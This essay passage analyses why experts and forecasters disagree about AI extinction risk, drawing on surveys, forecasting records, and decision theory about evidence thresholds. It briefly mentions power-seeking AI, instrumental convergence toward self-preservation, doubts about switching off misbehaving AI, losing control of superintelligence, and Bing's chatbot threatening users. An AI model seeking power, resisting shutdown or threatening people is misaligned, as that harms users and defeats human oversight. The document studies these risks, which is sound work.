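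The groups also differed in which evidence they would find informative. The most informative questions for skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways, while those for concerned participants were about research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Evidence about near-term economic effects mattered little to either group, but both would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. This could be deference, though Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information.

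"Severe harm" in the thousand-year question covers extinction, a halving of the population, or human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Much of the dispute is about when such harm would happen. The concerned group expected most of the risk to fall before 2100, whereas the skeptics spread it over the full thousand years. If the chance of severe harm is the same every year and adds up to a 30% risk over 1,000 years, the risk before 2100 is less than 3%.

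The thousand-year question, though, added milder harms as well as more time. The question about the deaths of 60% of humanity helps separate the two effects, because it asked about a less severe outcome but kept the deadline of 2100. The groups still gave estimates of 1% and 32%. The longer horizon therefore probably explains much of why the groups' answers to the thousand-year question were closer, unless the questions about well-being explain it.

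Some differences went beyond AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants tended to start from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, as humans did with many large mammals. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

### Does the gap change a ranking?

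The skeptics' estimate of 0.12%, spread evenly over about 75 years, is a chance of roughly 1.6 in 100,000 a year. If every existential catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, this would mean about 128,000 expected deaths a year. The concerned group's estimate of 20% would mean about 21 million. Both figures are slightly too high, since some people would survive a collapse.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 167, but under either one, extinction ranks first by expected deaths in the four-hazard example, well above the pandemic's 10,000 a year. A median skeptic who ranks hazards by probability times deaths therefore has the same top priority as a median concerned participant.

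Extinction ranks first by expected deaths only if its probability by 2100 is above about 0.01%, and not every skeptic's estimate was that high. The lowest final estimate was 0.0001%, or about 100 expected deaths a year, which would put extinction below faulty advice and roughly level with the infrastructure failure. Many participants stressed how uncertain such long-range forecasts are. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends measures called Belief and Plausibility for cases where ignorance matters more than randomness.

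At the skeptics' median probability, extinction ranks above faulty advice for any severity exponent above about 0.76. At the concerned group's median, the threshold falls to about 0.53. In the swap test, then, only people whose exponents lie between 0.53 and 0.76 would change their ranking of the two hazards. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 or 1 would keep the same ranking under either estimate.

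The gap between skeptics' and concerned participants' probabilities of extinction matters more when extinction is compared with a larger hazard. The Delphi panel gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If each catastrophe killed 10 million people, that would be about 420,000 expected deaths a year. Even if both groups weighted every death equally, the median skeptic would then rank weapons and cyberattacks above extinction, while the median concerned participant would rank extinction first.

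Skeptics also have a reason to pay more attention to disasters short of extinction. They estimate a 1% chance that AI kills over 60% of humanity, which implies at least 640,000 expected deaths a year, five times as many as their estimate for existential catastrophe implies. For someone who counts only living people, most of the danger in the skeptics' estimates therefore comes from disasters that leave survivors.

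One skeptic thought the disagreement shouldn't affect policy at all. This participant compared a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies with a 25% chance, and wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Engineers likewise treat a plant as unacceptable once its risk exceeds a tolerability limit, whether the risk is ten times too high or a thousand.

The two forecasts lead to very different expected values. A program that removed a tenth of the risk would save 4.8 million lives in expectation if the probability were 1%, and 120 million if it were 25%. Either figure would easily justify safety tests and incident reports. But a government considering a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which might be dangerous to enforce, would have good reason to want to know which probability was closer to the truth.

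### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze what guests said about AI in almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for pairs of premises that couldn't both be true. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

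Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether having many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

The table shows the average share of root disagreements of each type in three debates.

| Debate | Cause and effect | Forecasts | Current facts | Values or definitions |
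|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 15.2% |
| Jobs | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Human relationships | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 40.1% |

Values alone accounted for 11.1% of the roots in the debate about existential risk, less than their 16.6% share of the premises. So speakers disagreed about values less often than their reliance on values would suggest.

Values played a larger part in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the reductions she had measured, but he thought real human contact was preferable, a view that more data on loneliness wouldn't change. About a third of the disagreements in this debate concerned values. But the debate included only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and although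 value disagreements were more common than the premises would predict, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Some of the apparent disagreements were between compatible conclusions. Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% of those on jobs and 26% of those on relationships. An optimist might say that AI will create many new jobs and a pessimist that it will increase inequality, and both could be right.

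Speakers often leave their values unstated, so Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in premises that an argument needed but the speaker never mentioned. This step produced 42.5% of the value premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented.

This answers the objection for values that an argument depends on, but not for values that never came up. A guest who argues that people will always be able to control AI doesn't need to say how many deaths from faulty advice would be as bad as extinction. Two guests could differ greatly on that number without the models detecting it. Counting disagreements also doesn't show which ones matter most, because a single difference in values can reverse a ranking even if the speakers have ten disagreements about cause and effect.

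Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration also found more disagreement about forecasts and causes than about morality. This is useful support, since its participants had two months to bring up their values. But the organizers had asked them to explain why their probabilities of a catastrophe differed, so it is not surprising that they mostly discussed what makes a catastrophe likely.

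### AI experts by occupation

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared AI experts' views by occupation. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics. The table gives each group's average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

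| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

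The safety researchers stand out, but there were only about ten, and most came from a single fellowship program, which also funded the survey. A different ten might have given noticeably different answers.

Field found that beliefs clustered into two views, AI as a tool that people can control and AI as an agent that they can't. The two sides disagree mainly about what AI will be like. Someone who believes an off switch will always work can care as much about extinction as anyone else and still rank it low.

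Some respondents also took the risks seriously even though they thought them overstated. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. A respondent might think that 10% is far too high an estimate of the chance of extinction, but that a 0.1% chance is still worth worrying about.

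Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

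Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about it, rather than the reading making them worry. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, which for some contained arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, and their views hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their views hardly changed either.

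### Forecasters' recent records

If the dispute is largely about probabilities, each side's forecasting record is relevant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 2022 tournament on the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the outcomes concerned AI progress on difficult tests, and superforecasters had given these an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. For instance, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

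Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters made the larger error. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' smaller error on AI progress is not strong evidence for their higher estimates of extinction risk. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Participants with the best short-term records were about as worried about existential risk as the others.

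Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its panel predicted the length of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3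 hours and 6 minutes.

The same panel has raised its forecast of AI's importance since 2025. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where 8 is comparable to electricity, superforecasters' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap between them. These higher forecasts don't show that superforecasters now consider extinction more likely, because a technology can transform the world without killing everyone.

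People who worry about AI have a mixed forecasting record too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines 421 forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their predictions were close on most tests of AI ability, but they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue; the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

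Other worried forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%.

These records are better evidence of when powerful AI will arrive than of what will happen afterward. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Their estimate of existential catastrophe was low because they believed that AI systems would seldom develop goals that lead to extinction, that killing every human would remain difficult, and that society would respond to danger. A model's score on a mathematics test is poor evidence about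 any of these beliefs. Faster progress still gives the skeptics some reason to raise their estimates, because it leaves society less time to respond and could bring forward dangers that they expected after 2100.

### From skeptics to disciplines

None of these studies directly compares the three disciplines. Field's industry group consists of people who work on AI, not engineers who assess reactors or chemical plants, and most of the academics he contacted work on machine learning rather than social science. The adversarial collaboration was mainly between AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists. The gap between those groups (20% against 0.12%) doesn't show how far apart a safety engineer and a sociologist would be.

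Participants estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe or argued about whether one was likely, but they mostly didn't have to rank it against fraud, discrimination or faulty medical advice. One respondent to Field's survey made such a comparison, writing that the most pressing current risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The remark doesn't include the reasons for that ranking.

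Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, compared concern about different types of AI hazard. Across three experiments with 10,800 participants, people were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about existential risks. But the participants were members of the public, and their level of concern reflects both how likely they think a harm is and how bad they think it would be.

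To compare the disciplines, researchers could ask engineers, social scientists and catastrophic-risk researchers about probabilities and values separately. They would also have to include people who refuse to give a probability. The adversarial collaboration could not include them, because it selected skeptics by their numerical forecasts. A social scientist who thinks no one can put a meaningful number on an unprecedented event would not have qualified as a skeptic, however strongly she objected to ranking extinction first.

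## How much evidence each discipline requires

A researcher may leave extinction out of a ranking because she thinks nobody has good enough evidence to say anything about it, not because she thinks it unlikely or harmless. Every ranking depends on a standard for which claims to include, and the three disciplines tend to start from different standards.

Suppose the evidence so far gives a 20% chance that a hospital's new scan-reading software misses more tumors than doctors do. Researchers in different disciplines could all accept that estimate and still respond differently. Many social scientists would leave the harm off their list because it hasn't been established. A safety engineer would be more likely to keep the software switched off because nobody has shown that it is safe. A catastrophic-risk researcher would multiply 20% by the number of deaths the missed tumors would cause, then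 rank the risk by the result.

### Three starting points

Many quantitative social scientists guard against false positives, or reports of effects that don't exist. By convention, they report a difference between two groups only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. This makes false negatives, or missed effects, more common. Suppose hiring software shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. An audit of 200 applications from each group would detect the difference only about 27% of the time. Loosening the standard from 5% to 20% would raise the detection rate to about 53%, but one in five audits of fair software would then find a difference.

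The philosopher Douglas points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that researchers can reduce both false positives and false negatives at once only by using a better test. With 1,000 applications from each group, for example, the audit would detect the bias about 86% of the time under the original standard. Social scientists who interview people harmed by AI may never run a significance test.

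Safety engineers tend to require evidence of safety, as the strong precautionary principle does. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows why. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, recounts that engineers at the company that supplied the rocket seals advised against launching in freezing weather, and that their managers overruled them after NASA objected. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the rate at about 1 in 100. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), nine earlier successful launches had made it easier to neglect the warnings. But nine safe flights shift the relative odds of those two rates by less than 10%, while one explosion shifts them by a factor of about 1,000.

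*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the same imbalance in AI testing. Suppose a rate of one harmful answer in a million is acceptable and two in a million is not. If testers get 10,000 answers without a harmful one, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by about 1%. A single harmful answer roughly doubles the odds that it isn't. No practical number of tests can rule out a very rare harm, so anyone who insists on proof of safety from tests alone could keep every AI system out of use.

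Catastrophic-risk researchers tend to assign a probability to a hazard even when the case for it rests on argument rather than precedent. Someone who finds the case for extinction mostly unconvincing might still give extinction a 2% probability, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Weak evidence lowers a hazard's estimated probability but doesn't exclude it from consideration. The drawback is that a potentially enormous loss can outrank a well-documented moderate one even when the argument for it is poor. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments for roughly this reason.

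### Inductive risk

There may be no purely scientific way to choose between these standards. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

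The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* illustrates it with a hospital and a court. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

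Douglas argues that scientists face the same choice long before they accept a theory. In a study completed in 1978, researchers fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had cancer. A pathologist who counts doubtful cases as tumors may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead regulators to be too strict, while one who doesn't may lead them to be too lax. An editor who decides whether an AI system helped to cause a death faces a similar choice, so even incident records can depend on which mistake the editor would rather make.

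The philosopher Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought scientists could avoid deciding how much evidence is enough by reporting probabilities and accepting no hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but too low to justify inoculating a child, so a scientist who declared the batch "safe" would mislead either the vet or the doctor. Jeffrey would instead give both of them the probability and let each decide.

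Catastrophic-risk researchers who publish probabilities are doing roughly what Jeffrey recommended. Rudner had already objected that anyone who states that a probability is 10% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept those hypotheses either, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the fact that physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them. Jeffrey seems right that one standard can't suit every decision, but someone still has to judge the slides before anyone can report a probability.

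### The action threshold

If a probability is available, the costs of the two errors determine how high it must be to justify action. Let p be the probability that a danger is real. A false alarm, or acting when there is no danger, costs c. A miss, or failing to act when the danger is real, costs m. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)c and the expected cost of not acting is pm, so acting is better when

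pm > (1 − p)c

which rearranges to

p > c/(c + m)

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 95% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 1,000 times | about 0.1% |
| 1 million times | about 0.0001% |

A regulator who waits until she is 95% sure that hiring software discriminates is therefore acting as though a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. She might be surprised to hear it. (The 5% convention in statistics doesn't imply this, because a significant result doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true.)

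Medical researchers use the same formula to work out when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although it isn't widely used in clinical practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds the patient's own values to the calculation. Suppose an untreated disease has a 25% chance of causing a stroke, a drug prevents 80% of those strokes, and the drug causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients. Someone who considers bleeding as bad as a stroke should take the drug if the disease is more than 5% likely. If they consider bleeding twice as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. Two patients who each have a 7% chance of the disease could therefore reasonably make different choices while agreeing on the medical evidence.

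The harm from a miss should be counted as only the loss that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the whole disaster. If extinction is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary ban on superintelligence, a ban that would certainly prevent extinction is justified when the probability of extinction is above about 0.1%. The skeptics' median estimate of 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration is just above that threshold. If the ban would prevent extinction in only one case in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%, well above the skeptics' estimate.

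### Larger stakes and a lower bar

Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", follows from the formula. If the harm from a false alarm stays the same, the threshold falls as the possible loss grows. He compares the seven people who died on *Challenger* with the eight billion whom AI might kill, and suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. He therefore thinks that setting the danger aside requires a far stronger case than taking it seriously. He doesn't think the doubts of some leading AI researchers are enough, unless those researchers have also considered how likely they are to be wrong.

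Critics might object that engineers had real data on rocket seals, while nobody has any on extinction. Price replies that this is a difference of degree, since nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and that analysts often have to work with rough expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice. He concedes that his principle could prohibit almost anything if people invoked it for tiny probabilities, as Pascal's mugger does, but answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. His argument therefore still depends on those probabilities and won't persuade anyone who thinks they are worthless.

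Large stakes can also count against a precaution. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) applies the slogan to cold fusion, which two chemists claimed in 1989 to have produced in a tabletop experiment. Most physicists soon dismissed the claim. The paper, some of whose authors work on cold fusion, argues that the possible loss of cheap, clean energy was a reason to keep considering it. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks superintelligence might cure most diseases can ask for a low standard of evidence too. If an unnecessary ban would do a tenth as much harm as extinction, the threshold is about 9%, not 0.1%. Price's principle is therefore a better argument for investigating a warning, which does little harm, than for any particular ban.

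### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates themselves. They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Risks can also be calculated from theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Nobody has such a model of AI companies and governments. Without comparable cases or a model,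 forecasters have to use subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good track record is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare catastrophes. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, the second forecaster would overstate the danger ten-thousandfold. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would still take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to guess high.

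They also make the political argument that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the estimates behind them, which reverses Price's burden of proof.

The main reply is that a government still sets priorities when it declines to estimate a probability. Suppose it turns down a $1 billion safety program that would avert $10 trillion in losses if the danger is real. If it cares about expected losses, it is acting as though the danger has a probability below 1 in 10,000, even if no official has estimated it. A reader's comment under the essay adds that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI development is likely to increase it.

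They still recommend acting, through policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible, but it rules out any measure that is justified only if the danger is serious, so a government that adopts the rule in effect goes without insurance. Their point about track records still holds, because even if a government has to act on some number, that doesn't make a forecaster's 10% any more reliable.

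### Waiting for more evidence

Casper and colleagues worry that a high standard of evidence favors dangers that are easy to study. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot insults a minority group more easily than whether it subtly associates the group with worse jobs. Companies also control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

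Some critics compare recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with older campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is uncomfortable but selective, because it uses debates in which the warnings turned out to be right. It doesn't show how often waiting for evidence has prevented an expensive mistake.

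Social scientists have their own reason to be careful about excluding extinction for lack of evidence, because a politician may exclude biased hiring software on the same grounds. Opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill complained that there was little evidence of AI causing mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research center, said much the same about discrimination, calling action against it "a solution in search of a problem". Social scientists can answer that audits have documented the bias in hiring software, but they then have to defend their view of how much documentation is enough.

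Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and document risks. The action threshold, the probability of disaster above which a measure is worth its cost, supports this recommendation. If an AI disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage, a reporting rule that costs $100 million and would prevent 5% of the damage is worthwhile if the disaster is more than 0.2% likely. A moratorium that costs $100 billion and would prevent half the damage is worthwhile only if the disaster is more than 20% likely. Someone who puts the probability at 5% should therefore support the reporting rule and oppose the moratorium. How much evidence is enough depends on the measure, even for one person considering one danger.

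### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report two more numbers. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

He explains them with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could all have stars too. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

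For an AI catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- probability = C/(C + N)

At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the median estimate was 0.1% among skeptics and 25% among concerned participants. Lohn shows that both groups could nevertheless have had the same Belief.

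| | Catastrophe (C) | No catastrophe (N) | Ignorance (I) | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this case the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, so Lohn presents the table only as a mathematical possibility. He expects from their arguments that the concerned group actually had a higher C and the skeptics a higher N.

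The table also shows that a probability can rest on very little evidence. If the concerned group moved 0.1 percentage points from ignorance to certainty that there would be no catastrophe, their probability of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 17%. The same change would barely affect the skeptics' figure.

Lohn acknowledges that experts using his method would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Combining opinions is also awkward. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, their combined Belief is 3% under one standard rule and 4.2% under another. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming, and says his main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure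 it more accurately. He asks policymakers to request not only a probability but also the strength of the evidence for and against the catastrophe.

This would make disagreements clearer, but it wouldn't produce a ranking. If the threshold for action is 0.1%, the concerned group's Belief of 0.05% falls below it and their Plausibility of 99.85% far exceeds it, so someone has to decide how much weight to give ignorance.

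### Unknown is different from unlikely

People's attitudes to ignorance don't always fit ordinary probability theory. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black. The second suggests the opposite, because yellow wins either way. No single set of probabilities explains both preferences. Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds, does explain them, because people know the exact odds only for red and for "black or yellow".

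Ambiguity aversion should move extinction up a ranking of hazards, because an ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight to the unfavorable end of a range of possible probabilities. Suppose two hazards would each kill a million people. The first has a known probability of 1%. The second has a probability somewhere between 0% and 2%, with a best guess of 1%. Both cause 10,000 expected deaths, but an ambiguity-averse person will consider the second worse. A researcher who drops extinction from the ranking because its probability is unknown is treating that probability as zero, which ambiguity aversion doesn't require.

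When people rank actions, ambiguity aversion can count against work on rare catastrophes. Suppose testing medical chatbots would certainly save 150 lives, while research on extinction would save between 0 and 400 in expectation, with a best guess of 200. An ambiguity-averse donor might choose the testing. An observer could easily conclude that she thinks extinction is unlikely, when her objection is that nobody knows how much the research would help.

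New information could distinguish the two attitudes. If scientists established that the second hazard's probability was exactly 1%, the same as the earlier best guess, an ambiguity-averse person would worry less about the hazard, while someone who had privately assumed the probability was near zero would worry more.

### How much of this is about values?

Two researchers can both put the probability of a danger at 3% and still disagree about whether there is enough evidence to act, because one would act at 0.1% and the other would wait for 95%. Their disagreement is entirely about whether it would be worse to act needlessly or to fail to act when the danger is real.

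Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on how bad each error would be. It is an empirical question whether people who forecast elections well can also forecast extinction, and whether long theoretical arguments have usually misled people. Whether Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation about track records is correct also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a ban.

A practical test is to agree on one action and on how bad each error would be, and then see whether the disagreement goes away. This won't work for someone who refuses to give a probability, but she could still answer Lohn's two questions. If she and a catastrophic-risk researcher gave the same answers and still disagreed about whether to act, they would probably be disagreeing about how to treat ignorance. This may not be a moral question, since some philosophers would say that it concerns what is rational.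 Either way, more facts about AI could settle it only by reducing the ignorance.

Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence a person asks for, but can't serve as evidence. Extinction would kill eight billion people, which is a good reason to investigate a 1% chance of it, but not a reason to believe that the chance is 10%.
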